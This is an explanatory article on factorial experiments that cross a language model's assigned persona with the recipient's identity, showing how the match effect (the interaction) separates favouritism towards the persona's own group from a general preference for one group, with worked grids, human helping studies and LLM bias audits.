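# Factorial designs that cross a model's persona with the recipient's identity to isolate similarity effects

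## The question the design answers and the terms it uses

A factorial design is an experiment that varies two or more factors and tests every combination of them. Researchers can use one to find out why a language model treats some people better than others. They vary the identity they tell the model to adopt and, independently, the identity of the person it helps or judges. This lets them distinguish favouritism towards people who resemble the model's assigned identity from a preference for one group regardless of that identity. Psychologists developed the method around 1970 in studies of human helpers, and most of the experiments that apply it to language models date from 2025 and 2026.

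Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is a Christian. The model reads a request for help with overdue rent from a man who mentions his church, and rates how deserving the request is on a scale from 1 to 10. It answers 8. The researcher then changes the church to a mosque, leaves every other word alone, and the model answers 6. (These are made-up numbers.)

The model may have favoured the Christian because he resembles the character it is playing, or it may rate Christians higher whatever character it plays. Both explanations predict an 8 and a 6, so a thousand more requests to the same Christian character would measure the two-point gap more precisely but would not help to choose between the two explanations.

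A second character does help. The researcher tells the model that it is a Muslim and shows it the same two requests. If the ratings swap, so that the Muslim now gets 8 and the Christian 6, the model is favouring recipients who share its character's religion. If the ratings stay the same, the model prefers Christian recipients whichever character it plays. The Muslim character might also give both men a 7. One character then favours its own group and the other favours neither, which is called one-sided favouritism.

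The two men owe the same rent and tell the same story, so a model that rated need alone would have given them the same number. Because the ratings differ, something besides need must affect them, and the remedy depends on what it is. If the model favours people who resemble its character, it will favour Christians when deployed as a Christian counsellor and Muslims when deployed as a Muslim counsellor. If it has a general preference for Christians, it will favour them in both roles, and rewriting the character will not remove the bias. An auditor who has tested only the Christian character cannot tell which bias the model has.

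### Likeness and concern in human helping

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people help those who resemble them. Wolfson (1978), in *Individual and situational determinants of altruism and helping behaviour*, describes an experiment that Krebs published in 1975, in which participants believed another person was in pain. Their physical reactions were stronger if they also believed this person shared their personality and values, and those who reacted with the most empathy were the most willing to make sacrifices to help. Daniel Batson argued that similarity, like kinship or friendship, leads people to take another's point of view and so feel compassion, which can make them want to help for the other person's own sake. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, proposed instead that people help those close to them because they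 see part of themselves in those people, a feeling the researchers called "oneness". They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had just lost their home, and to say how much help they would give. The students also rated their compassion and chose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed the relationship. Compassion predicted help until the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness on its own then explained 30% of the variation in help, and compassion less than 0.5%. Two further studies found the same pattern. Batson doubted that people ever really merge themselves with others, and his group responded with new data. A rejoinder, *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, rejected those data as an inadequate test.

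The regressions are weaker evidence about motive than they look, because Cialdini and his co-authors assigned the closeness of the relationship but only measured compassion and oneness, and the help was hypothetical. Both camps accepted that people do more for those they feel close to, but disagreed about why. A crossed experiment on a language model addresses the point they agreed on by measuring, from the model's answers, whether it helps more when the recipient is more like its persona. It doesn't show whether anything in the model corresponds to compassion or oneness.

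### Factors, cells and effects

A factor is anything the experimenter varies on purpose. This design has two, the persona and the recipient identity. The persona is the identity the researcher tells the model to adopt, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The recipient identity is the group label, name or description of the person or agent that the model helps, judges or responds to. The scenario, here the overdue rent, is the task or story that stays the same while the two factors change.

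A cell is one combination of a persona and a recipient identity, so two persona religions and two recipient religions make four cells. A full crossing pairs every persona with every recipient identity on the same scenarios. A persona's in-group is the recipients who share its group, and its out-group is all other recipients.

A main effect is the average effect of one factor over all levels of the other. To get the main effect of the recipient's religion, the researcher averages the ratings that both personas gave the Christian, does the same for the Muslim, and compares the two averages. The persona can also have a main effect. For example, a model might rate every recipient higher when it plays a Christian, which would be generosity rather than favouritism.

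An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose each persona gives 8 to recipients of its own religion and 6 to recipients of the other. The recipient's religion makes a difference of 2 under either persona, but in opposite directions. Christian and Muslim recipients therefore both average 7, and the main effect of the recipient's religion is zero. The favouritism appears only in the interaction, so anyone who looked only at those two averages would call the model impartial.

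A simple effect is the difference between two recipients under one persona, such as the two-point gap that the Christian persona produced. The match effect is the average outcome in the cells where persona and recipient share the attribute, minus the average in the cells where they do not. In this example it is 8 minus 6, or two points. In a two-by-two grid, the match effect is another way to express the interaction.

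### What an audit of one identity at a time can measure

Most audits of language models in hiring vary the candidate's identity but not the evaluator's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied each, but never both at once. They tested six small models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download.

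In one setup the system prompt made the model a recruitment agent, with no race or gender of its own. The candidate's profile gave a gender or a race and stated that no other background was available, and the model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to that candidate. In the other setup the system prompt made the model a job-seeker with a stated gender or race, and the model scored its own interest in the job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also varied the wording of the advertisements, which was their main concern. For race they wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job titles. One advertisement in each pair used inclusive language about equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that research on elite hiring has linked to exclusion. The average scores over the six models were as follows.

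| Race or ethnicity in the prompt | Recruiter, inclusive wording | Recruiter, exclusionary wording | Job-seeker, inclusive wording | Job-seeker, exclusionary wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |

Exclusionary wording lowered the recruiter's score by 2.20 points for Black candidates and by 1.00 for white ones. That is an interaction, but between the candidate's race and the wording of the advertisement. Despite the larger drop, Black candidates still scored slightly above white candidates under exclusionary wording, because they had started far ahead under inclusive wording. Mistral was an exception, with non-white candidates 1.27 points behind white ones under exclusionary wording.

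The gender experiment used 40 other advertisements, half with competitive, dominant vocabulary and half with cooperative vocabulary. Acting as recruiters, the models gave women an average score of 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The shift was statistically significant for women but not for men. However, Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the two shifts separately, so these results do not establish that the shifts differ. A claim of interaction needs a test of the difference between them.

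None of this bears on similarity, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not set out to study. The recruiter had no race, so every recruiter score comes from a neutral cell, one in which the persona, the recipient or both carry no group identity. Under inclusive wording, Black candidates scored 1.29 points above white ones, which is good evidence that the label alone changes the score. It is unknown whether giving the recruiter a white persona would narrow the gap, or whether a Black persona would widen it.

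The job-seeker persona had a race, but it was rating an advertisement, so nobody in that setup received help or judgment from the model. The result closest to a similarity effect is the drop in interest with exclusionary wording, which was 0.68 points for white personas, 1.60 for Black personas, and 0.73 when the prompt gave no race. One might read this as personas reacting to how well a workplace would suit people like them.

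The two halves also cannot be combined afterwards. For each version of an advertisement, one half has four cells with a labelled candidate and an unlabelled recruiter, and the other has four cells with a labelled job-seeker and no candidate. A full crossing of the four groups would have sixteen cells, each with a label on both sides. The halves measure different things, recommendation in one and interest in the other, so subtracting one result from the other would have no clear meaning.

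### Helping experiments that varied both sides

Social psychologists faced the same difficulty in street experiments. In 1971, Emswiller, Deaux and Willits studied requests for a dime to make a phone call. They crossed the appearance of the person asking with that of the person asked, each of whom was either a "hippie" or a conventionally dressed "straight". Wolfson reports that each group gave more readily to its own members. The asker's clothes correspond to the recipient's identity in a language-model experiment, and the clothes of the person asked correspond to the model's persona.

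Tidy clothes give askers a general advantage. *Effects of similarity and tourist status on prosocial behavior* (Nelson, 2009) lists half a dozen studies in which formally dressed people got the most compliance. If the askers had approached only straights, this advantage could have explained a preference for straight askers. But they also approached hippies, and the advantage cannot explain why hippies preferred to give to other hippies.

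Nelson's own experiment had one population of helpers. A young man stopped 605 people in four Spanish cities and asked to borrow a phone, speaking Spanish or English and wearing either a Spanish football shirt or a foreign one. He got the most help when he spoke Spanish in a Spanish shirt and the least when he spoke English in a foreign shirt, which Nelson took as support for similarity. Nelson may be right, but every helper had to speak fluent Spanish, so the result cannot separate a preference for similar people from other reasons a request in Spanish is easier to grant, such as being easier to understand. Of the people the man addressed in English, 116 said they could not understand it, and Nelson dropped them from the sample. An older study by Feldman, which Nelson summarises, shows how much a single population can mislead. Compatriots were treated better than foreigners in Paris and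 Boston, but worse in Athens.

Some experiments had two groups of helpers but identified them by place. Hensley, again in Nelson's summary, found that well-dressed men got more help at an airport and badly dressed men got more at a bus station. This looks like a clean interaction if the crowds differed as their surroundings suggest and nothing else about an airport affects helping. Wegner and Crano (1975), in *Racial Factors in Helping Behavior*, raised this problem with earlier work on race, in which researchers had found Black helpers in Black districts and white helpers in white ones. They also objected that several studies had used one Black and one white "victim" of each sex, so a quirk of one actor could be mistaken for an effect of race.

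Their own experiment fixed both faults. Twelve student experimenters, three for each combination of race and sex, walked the halls of one large university and dropped a deck of 500 computer cards a step away from an unsuspecting student. Each experimenter did this to twelve students, three for each combination of race and sex, 144 in all. Students who immediately bent down to help counted as helpers. Black students helped Black experimenters 75% of the time and white experimenters 17% of the time. White students helped both 44% of the time.

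Across all the students who saw the cards fall, Black experimenters got help in nearly 60% of cases and white experimenters in about 30%. This difference came entirely from the Black students, so the average wrongly suggests a general preference for Black recipients. Wegner and Crano could identify the one-sided favouritism only because they tested both groups. If they had tested only white students, they would have found no preference, while testing only Black students would have revealed a very large one without showing whether white students shared it.

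They could not say why the pattern was lopsided. Black students may have been a more cohesive group than Black city residents, or belonging to a small minority on a mostly white campus may have made race more salient to them. An experimenter can choose which bystanders to approach but cannot assign their race, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result. With a language model, the researcher can assign the identity by changing one line of the instructions and keeping the model and scenario the same. Any reliable difference between the two sets of answers then comes from that line, though it may partly reflect associations the wording has beyond the group itself.

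## Why favouring one's own kind shows up as an interaction

A full crossing gives an average score for every cell. Each of these cell means is the sum of four parts:

cell mean = grand mean + persona effect + recipient effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average of all the cells. The persona effect is a persona's average over all recipients minus the grand mean, so it measures how generous that persona is to everybody. The recipient effect is a recipient identity's average over all personas minus the grand mean, so it measures how well everybody treats that group. The interaction is what remains in a cell after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. It is positive when a persona treats a recipient better than one would expect from the persona's general generosity and the recipient's popularity.

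Suppose a model rates how much help it would give to members of two groups, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 100. Under persona A it gives 67 to recipient A and 53 to recipient B. Under persona B it gives 49 to recipient A and 51 to recipient B. The grand mean is 55. Persona A averages 60, so its effect is +5. Recipient A averages 58, so its effect is +3. The grand mean and these two effects add up to 63, but the model gave 67 for persona A with recipient A, so the interaction in that cell is +4. The same subtraction gives +4 for persona B with recipient B, and −4 in the two cells where persona and recipient differ.

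All four interactions have the same size because they are deviations from averages, so they must add up to zero along every row and column of the grid. In a two-by-two grid, a +4 in one corner requires a −4 in each neighbouring corner and a +4 in the opposite one. The whole interaction is therefore a single number, added to the matched cells and subtracted from the mismatched ones.

### Match as the product of two codes

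Statisticians reach the same result by coding the factors. Let P be +1 for persona A and −1 for persona B, and let R be +1 for recipient A and −1 for recipient B. The product P × R is +1 when the persona and recipient match and −1 when they differ.

| Persona and recipient | P | R | P × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A to B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B to A | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B to B | −1 | −1 | +1 |

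The product is +1 whenever persona and recipient share a group and −1 whenever they do not. A researcher who adds a variable called "match" to the analysis has therefore added the interaction under another name. With these codes the four parts of a cell mean become

score = g + a × P + b × R + c × (P × R)

where g is the grand mean. In the example a is 5, b is 3 and c is 4. A main effect compares two averages, one of which lies above the grand mean and the other equally far below it, so it is twice the coefficient. The main effect of the persona is 10, that of the recipient is 6, and the match effect is 8.

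The equation also gives an exact account of what a researcher learns from one persona. Under persona A, P is always +1, and the gap between recipient A and recipient B works out as 2b + 2c. In words,

gap under persona A = main effect of the recipient + match effect

Here the gap is 14 points, the sum of a main effect of 6 and a match effect of 8. A main effect of 14 with no match effect would produce the same gap, as would the reverse, so this gap alone is not enough to separate the two effects. Under persona B, the gap between the same two recipients is the main effect minus the match effect, or −2. The main effect of the recipient is therefore half the sum of the two gaps, and the match effect is half their difference.

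### Two models that look alike under one persona

The following two grids put this to work. One model favours whichever group its persona belongs to, and the other favours group A.

| Persona and recipient | Model that favours its persona's group | Model that favours group A |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 60 | 60 |
| A to B | 50 | 50 |
| B to A | 50 | 60 |
| B to B | 60 | 50 |
| Main effect of the persona | 0 | 0 |
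| Main effect of the recipient | 0 | 10 |
| Match effect | 10 | 0 |

The model that favours its persona's group shows a match effect and no main effects, like the Christian and Muslim personas that each gave 8 to their own religion and 6 to the other. The model that favours group A gives recipient A an average of 60 and recipient B an average of 50, a recipient main effect of 10. Its match effect is zero because its matched cells are 60 and 50, and its mismatched cells are too. Both models give scores of 60 and 50 under persona A, so only persona B's scores can distinguish them.

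Papers report the same interaction on different scales, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Many use the difference in differences, which is the gap between the two recipients under one persona minus the same gap under the other. For the model that favours its persona's group, the gap between recipient A and recipient B is 10 under persona A and −10 under persona B, so the difference in differences is 20. The match effect is the average of the two matched cells minus the average of the two mismatched cells, which is 10. In a two-by-two grid, the difference in differences is always twice the match effect. In Wegner and Crano's experiment with the dropped computer cards, for example, the difference in differences is 58 percentage points and the match effect is 29.

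In a regression table, the coefficient on the product also depends on how the groups are coded. With codes of +1 and −1, it is 5 for this model, half the match effect of 10. Many researchers code the groups as 1 and 0 instead, which makes the coefficient for the same answers 20, the full difference in differences.

The choice of codes also changes what the coefficient on the recipient means. With codes of 1 and 0, it is the recipient's simple effect under the persona coded 0. If A is 1 and B is 0, the coefficient is −10 for the model that favours its persona's group, because persona B scores recipient A 10 points lower than recipient B. A reader who mistook this for a main effect would conclude that the model is biased against group A, even though both groups receive the same average score.

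### More than two groups

Most attributes have more than two values. With five religions, there are 25 cells, five matched and twenty mismatched. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) bases its "empathy gap score" on the match effect. This contrast removes both main effects if the grid has the same groups on both sides, every cell has data, and every cell counts equally.

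Suppose there are k groups. Let g be the grand mean, p_i the effect of persona i, r_j the effect of recipient j, and x_ij their interaction. Let S be the sum of the interactions in the k matched cells.

- Each persona and each recipient appears in exactly one matched cell. The persona effects add up to zero and so do the recipient effects, so both drop out. The matched cells average g + S/k.
- Each persona and each recipient appears in exactly k − 1 mismatched cells, so their effects drop out again. The interactions of the whole grid add up to zero, so those in the mismatched cells must add up to −S. There are k(k − 1) such cells, and they average g − S/(k(k − 1)).
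- Subtracting one average from the other leaves S/k + S/(k(k − 1)), which simplifies to S/(k − 1).

The result does not depend on p or r. With two groups and an interaction of +5 in each matched cell, the formula gives 10/1 = 10, the same match effect as in the table above.

The conditions matter because the proof depends on how often each group appears in the matched and mismatched cells. If the researcher never ran persona B with recipient B on the model that favours group A, the only matched cell left would be a 60. The mismatched cells are a 50 and a 60, which average 55. The subtraction would then give a match effect of 5, even though the model's responses don't depend on its persona. Unequal numbers of labels per group can produce a false match effect in the same way.

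### Hostility between two particular groups

The match effect is the whole interaction when there are two groups, but only part of it when there are three or more. The rest can reflect relations between particular pairs of groups. For example, a model might give everyone 50 under every persona, except that personas A and B give each other's groups only 32.

| | Recipient A | Recipient B | Recipient C |
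|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Persona B | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Persona C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The matched cells average 50 and the mismatched cells 44, so the match effect is 6. But no persona treats its own group better than it treats every other group. Personas A and B give members of group C exactly what they give their own, and persona C treats all groups the same. The match effect arises only because A and B give less to each other's groups. A paper that reported only the match effect would describe this model as mildly partial to its own kind and miss this pattern.

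The match effect accounts for only a fifth of this interaction, measured by the sum of squares over the nine cells. The feud is easier to find by calculating a difference in differences for each pair of groups. It is 36 for A and B, zero for A and C, and zero for B and C. The average is 12, which is again twice the match effect. The average over all pairs is twice the match effect for any number of groups, so the pairwise figures break the match effect down exactly. If a model favoured its own kind in general, the figures would all be of similar size.

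Biologists have worked through this problem in detail because they face it when testing whether a population has adapted to where it lives. They move plants, parasites or other organisms between sites and measure how well each population does at each site. The population corresponds to the persona and the site to the recipient, so a population at its home site is a matched cell. In *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013) write each measurement as the sum of a constant, an effect of the population, an effect of the site, a bonus for being at home, and a remainder specific to that population and site. The bonus is the match effect, and a feud would appear in the remainder.

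Many researchers had been using narrower comparisons. One compares a population at home with the same population elsewhere, which uses a single row of the grid. A population with a rich home site then looks well adapted even if every other population would thrive there too. Another compares a site's residents with newcomers to that site, which uses a single column, so a vigorous population looks well adapted even if it would beat the residents everywhere else. The second problem also arises with language models. If an audit varies the persona but keeps the recipient Christian, a Christian persona that is generous to everyone can appear to favour Christians.

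Both narrower comparisons equal the match effect when averaged over all the groups, but the main effects still add scatter from group to group, which can make the match effect harder to detect. Blanquart and colleagues simulated 100 populations that had adapted to their sites, and repeatedly drew eight of them for a complete transplant experiment. A test that removed both main effects detected the adaptation in 80% of the draws. Comparing residents with newcomers detected it in 68%, and comparing home with away in only 9%, because the simulated sites differed greatly in quality. These percentages depend on the simulation's settings, but the reason for the ranking also applies to language models. If a model rates some groups much higher than others under every persona, a test built on the separate gaps within each persona can miss a real match effect.

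An influential rule among biologists was even stricter: a set of populations counted as locally adapted only if every one of them outperformed the newcomers at its own site. Blanquart and colleagues rejected this rule in favour of the average, partly because each added population makes the rule harder to satisfy, so a larger experiment is less likely to find adaptation. But as the grid with the feud shows, the average can be positive when most of the groups show no favouritism, so a researcher who reports it ought to report the pairwise figures as well.

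They also recommended against testing for local adaptation with only two populations. After the constant, the two main effects and the match effect are accounted for, a grid of k groups has (k − 1)² − 1 independent numbers left to describe relations between particular pairs. That is eight for four groups, three for three groups and zero for two. If the researcher in the example had left out group C, the scores would have been 50, 32, 32 and 50, with a match effect of 18. The researcher could not tell from those four numbers whether the model favours its own kind in general or has picked up a hostility between A and B in particular.

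This limits what an experiment with two groups can support. With enough scenarios, it can establish that a model playing a Christian or a Muslim favours recipients of the persona's own religion over recipients of the other. Concluding that the model favours similar people in general requires more groups, because more scenarios about Christians and Muslims would provide no evidence about Hindus and Buddhists. Blanquart and colleagues argue that one should then compare the match effect with the variation between pairs of groups, not with the variation between individual measurements.

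### Actors, partners and relationships

Psychologists use the same four-part sum, called the social relations model, to study how people perceive and treat one another. David Kenny developed it with colleagues. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) introduces it with the example of Alan, who meets Debby in a bar and thinks she is very intelligent. He may think so of most people, which is an actor effect. Most people may think so of Debby, which is a partner effect. Or he may rate her higher than he rates others and higher than others rate her, which is a relationship effect. For language models, the actor effect corresponds to the persona effect, the partner effect to the recipient effect, and the relationship effect to the interaction.

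To separate the three, a psychologist needs several people who each judge several others. One arrangement is the round robin, in which everyone in a group judges everyone else. Another is the block design, in which people in each of two groups judge only those in the other group, as men and women do at a speed-dating event. A grid of personas and recipients resembles half of a block design, since the personas judge the recipients but the recipients don't judge them.

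Relationship effects have a direction. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) gives the example of Sandy, who may trust Mark more than he trusts her, even after accounting for how trusting and how trusted each of them is in general. A grid of personas likewise has separate cells for persona A with recipient B and persona B with recipient A, and hostility may run in only one direction.

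Back and Kenny also point out that a single observation of each pair can't separate the effect of the relationship from chance. If Alan smiles at Debby once, he may like her or he may have heard a joke. Psychologists therefore observe each pair at least twice. Researchers testing a language model can similarly run each cell on several scenarios, so that a score of 67 in one cell doesn't depend only on the wording of one story.

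The social relations model treats people as a sample. Kenny says that it aims to estimate how much of the variation comes from actors, partners and relationships, not to estimate effects for specific persons. In the earlier table, it would attribute all the variation between cells to relationships for the model that favours its persona's group, and to partners for the model that favours group A. An auditor usually wants to know about specific groups as well. A relationship effect can have any cause. Alan may be drawn to Debby because they are alike, because they are different, or because she laughed at his joke. To learn whether likeness matters, a psychologist has to measure it and find out how much of the relationship effect it explains.

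### How much similarity explains among married couples

Marriage researchers have tried for decades to isolate the effect of similarity, but much of their evidence does not separate it from the effects of each spouse's own personality, as a crossed design would. Dyrenforth (2010), in *Big Five Personality and Relationship Satisfaction*, reviewed studies of whether couples with similar personalities are happier, and several had found that they are. In a study of 248 Israeli couples, for example, the similarity of the spouses' personality profiles correlated with marital satisfaction at 0.30 for wives and 0.33 for husbands. But those correlations did not account for each spouse's own personality.

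Dyrenforth illustrates the problem with a hypothetical couple who differ greatly in emotional stability and are unhappy together. To differ that much, one spouse must be very unstable, and unstable people tend to be dissatisfied with their marriages and to have dissatisfied spouses. One spouse's instability may therefore explain the couple's unhappiness even if the difference between them has no effect. Dyrenforth notes that a similarity score is essentially an interaction, so one can interpret it only after removing both partners' main effects. For two groups coded +1 and −1, the equivalence is exact because the absolute difference between two people's codes equals 1 minus their product.

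Dyrenforth then analysed three national surveys covering 3,277 married couples in Britain, 2,639 in Australia and 5,709 in Germany. The spouses had rated their own personalities on five broad traits and their satisfaction with life. In Britain and Australia they had also rated their marriages. Dyrenforth measured similarity in several ways, including the absolute difference on each trait and the correlation between the spouses' profiles, and estimated its effect alongside those of each spouse's own traits. The published version, *Predicting relationship and life satisfaction from personality in nationally representative samples* (2010), reports how much of the variance each component explained.

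| | Satisfaction with the relationship | Satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|
| Own personality (actor effects) | about 6% | 10% to 15% |
| Spouse's personality (partner effects) | 1% to 3% | 1% to 2% |
| Similarity, after removing both | less than 0.5% | less than 0.5% |

The small remaining effects of similarity were also inconsistent. Australian couples with similar profiles were slightly more satisfied with their marriages, but British couples were not. Similarity in agreeableness was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction in Germany but slightly lower in Britain. A substantial effect would have been hard to miss in samples this large, so Dyrenforth's results are good evidence that most of the apparent benefit of similar personalities comes from the personalities themselves. *Longitudinal Actor, Partner, and Similarity Effects of Personality on Well-Being*, a later study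 of 4,464 couples, used a more flexible statistical method and again found that similarity explained little compared with the actor and partner effects.

These figures do not predict how a language model will treat a recipient who shares its persona's religion, because they concern personality and satisfaction, while the audits concern group labels and help. The kind of similarity may matter too. PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, which covers a recent review of such research, reports that the evidence of a benefit was strongest for demographic traits such as race and education, though even there many studies found none. In the same review, studies that used basic matching methods often reported benefits from similarity, while those that adjusted for confounding factors tended to report weaker benefits or none.

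Researchers on marriage have to make these adjustments statistically because they cannot assign spouses. If few people are very unstable, nearly every couple with a large difference in stability includes one of them, so the analyst must estimate the effect of that person's instability and subtract it. In a full crossing of personas and recipients, a persona that is stingy to everyone lowers the matched and mismatched averages by the same amount, so its stinginess cancels in the difference between them and does not have to be estimated.

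## Crossing every persona with every recipient

The match effect is free of both main effects only if each persona and each recipient makes up the same share of the matched cells as of the mismatched ones. Researchers get this balance by doing five things, each of which prevents a different error. They choose a suitable attribute, use the same list of groups for personas and recipients, hold the scenario fixed, fill every cell, and randomise the order and labels in the model's input.

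### Building the grid

The attribute has to be one that both a persona and a recipient can have, such as religion, and it has to vary independently of other attributes. If every Christian in the experiment is white and every Muslim is Arab, a match effect may reflect religion, race or both.

The personas and recipients need to cover the same groups. Suppose the personas are a Christian and a Muslim, and the recipients are a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist. The atheist appears only in mismatched cells. If the model gives atheists 40 and everyone else 50 whatever its persona, the matched cells average 50 and the mismatched cells average 45. The researcher would then report a match effect of 5 even though the persona had no effect on what the model gave.

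Every persona should also judge every recipient in the same scenarios. If a researcher writes separate stories for each cell, and the Muslim persona happens to get sadder stories about Muslims, the extra sympathy increases the interaction effect and looks like favouritism.

An experiment by Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gives an idea of how large such an error can be. They had two copies of a model discuss a hard science question, one starting with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, and recorded how often each adopted the other's answer. Without personas, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 gave way differed by 34 percentage points depending on which copy started with the right answer. Changing the other agent's gender changed the rate by at most 2.6 points. If women had always started with the right answer, the effect of the answer would have hidden the effect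 of gender. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the opening answers in advance and ran the questions both ways, swapping which persona held the right answer.

Every cell needs data, because leaving out one matched cell can create a match effect where there is none, as happened with the model that favours group A. A model can also leave a cell partly empty by refusing to answer, and the analysis has to account for those refusals.

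The last step is to balance the order and labels of the options. If a model chooses between two recipients and the one who shares its persona's group always comes first, a tendency to choose the first option would look like favouritism. Adding more personas would not help, because the matching recipient would still come first every time. Putting each recipient first in half of the trials solves this. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes this kind of balancing for pairs of questions. The models received each pair in both orders, and where the options had letters, each answer was option A in one version and option B in the other.

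The labels on the options should have no meaning of their own. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model called Laya chose between "poor people", "rich people" and "can't answer". On one question, it chose "poor people" whether that option was labeled A or B. When the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown" replaced the letters, it switched to "rich people". The word labels also raised its share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions about social class from 1.25% to 14.34%.

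### Three grids of emotion ratings

Hou and colleagues crossed personas with recipients using 6,050 short accounts in which people described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. The system prompt gave the model a persona, such as "You are a Hindu". The task prompt attributed the account to a recipient, such as a Jew, and asked how intensely the recipient had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. Hou and colleagues used the predicted intensity as a measure of empathy.

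The study used separate grids for three attributes. The first had 18 names representing four racial or ethnic groups, the second had 21 nationalities and the third had five religions. Each grid also included an unspecified "person" as both persona and recipient, so the grids were 19 × 19, 22 × 22 and 6 × 6, or 881 cells in all. Each model made predictions for every account in every cell under seven prompt settings: a default, three other ways of assigning the persona, a scale from 0 to 10, and two ways of rewriting the account. This came to about 37 million predictions per model.

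The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B, whose weights anyone can download. They came out in mid-2024, so the results are for models that are now more than two years old.

To get the gap score, Hou and colleagues averaged each cell over the accounts, standardised the cell averages and then calculated the match effect without the unspecified person. This amounts to

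gap score = match effect / standard deviation of the cells

Multiplying a score by that standard deviation turns it back into points on the 100-point scale. The table gives the scores under the default prompt, with the points in brackets.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 (26.6) | 2.40 (29.4) | 1.97 (36.9) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 (5.2) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3.1) |
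| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

Of the 84 scores across all models, attributes and prompt settings, 77 are positive. Five of the seven negative scores come from the 70B model's religion grid. Its score there fell to −1.20 and −1.05 under the two prompts with the firmest instructions to stay in character, meaning it predicted stronger emotions for people of other religions than for people of its persona's own. The same two prompts raised the 8B model's nationality score to about 3.8. The 70B model's scores were also close to zero in several other settings, such as −0.07 for nationality under one of the strict prompts and 0.19 for race when the account named the emotion.

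The 8B model's grids also show hostility between particular pairs. Its lowest nationality rating came from a persona from Palestine judging a person from Israel, at about 11 points compared with 44 for the average cell. Ukrainian personas gave Russians low ratings too. These low ratings raise the match effect, as the feud between groups A and B did.

### What the standardised units mean

The 8B model's race score is 35 times the 70B model's in rating points, but less than three times as large in standardised units. Standardising divides each score by that model's standard deviation, which was 15.37 points for the 8B model but only 1.14 for the 70B model, because the 70B model gave nearly the same rating in every cell. Its race score of three-quarters of a point therefore becomes 0.66 in standardised units.

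In a two-group grid, a model that gives 60 in both matched cells and 50 in both mismatched cells has a standard deviation of 5 and a gap score of 10/5 = 2. A model that gives 55.1 in the matched cells and 54.9 in the mismatched cells has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap score of 0.2/0.1 = 2. So the score measures how much of the variation between cells depends on whether the persona and recipient match, not how much better the model treats its persona's own group.

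The highest possible score also rises with the number of groups. Excluding the unspecified person, it is 2 for two groups, 2.5 for five and 4.7 for 21. The 8B model's 2.40 for nationality therefore does not indicate a stronger preference than its 1.97 for religion. The religion score is closer to its maximum and corresponds to more rating points. Standardising helps compare a 10-point scale with a 100-point one, but measuring how much a recipient gains or loses requires the gap in points.

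### How unequal groups leak into the gap

Another problem with the race grid is that Hou and colleagues used several names for each group, such as "a Latino" and "an African American", but more for some groups than for others. With 18 names on each side, there are 86 matched pairs and 238 mismatched ones, and each group's share of the matched pairs differs from its share of the mismatched ones.

| Recipient's group | Names | Share of matched pairs | Share of mismatched pairs |
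|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5 | 29% | 27% |
| Black | 4 | 19% | 24% |
| Asian | 3 | 10% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 42% | 30% |

Hispanic recipients make up 36 of the 86 matched pairs, because each of the six Hispanic names is paired with all six Hispanic personas. They make up only 72 of the 238 mismatched pairs. If a model rates Hispanic recipients higher under every persona, this preference raises the matched average more than the mismatched one and adds to the gap between them, even though it has nothing to do with similarity.

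Suppose a model rates Hispanic recipients 60 and everyone else 50, whatever its persona. The matched pairs average 54.2 and the mismatched pairs 53.0, which creates a spurious match effect of 1.2 points. The 8B model did rate Hispanic recipients highest and Asian recipients lowest. Its white personas gave the highest ratings and its Black personas the lowest. With these lists, all four tendencies raise the matched average relative to the mismatched average.

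Leakage from main effects cannot explain the 8B model's score of 1.73, though. Even if main effects caused all the variation between cells, in the pattern that leaked most, these lists would produce a score of at most about 0.46. Mistral's 0.58 and the 70B model's 0.66 are also above 0.46, but leakage could account for most of each score. The 70B model's 0.19, and the 0.30 that Mistral scored when the accounts were in the third person, could be leakage alone.

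Averaging within groups first fixes this problem. The researcher averages the 18 × 18 grid of names into a 4 × 4 grid of groups, so that the 36 Hispanic pairs become one cell, and then compares the four matched cells with the twelve mismatched ones. Each group now makes up a quarter of each set. In the example, both averages become 52.5 and the false effect disappears. The nationality and religion grids don't need this step because they have one label per group.

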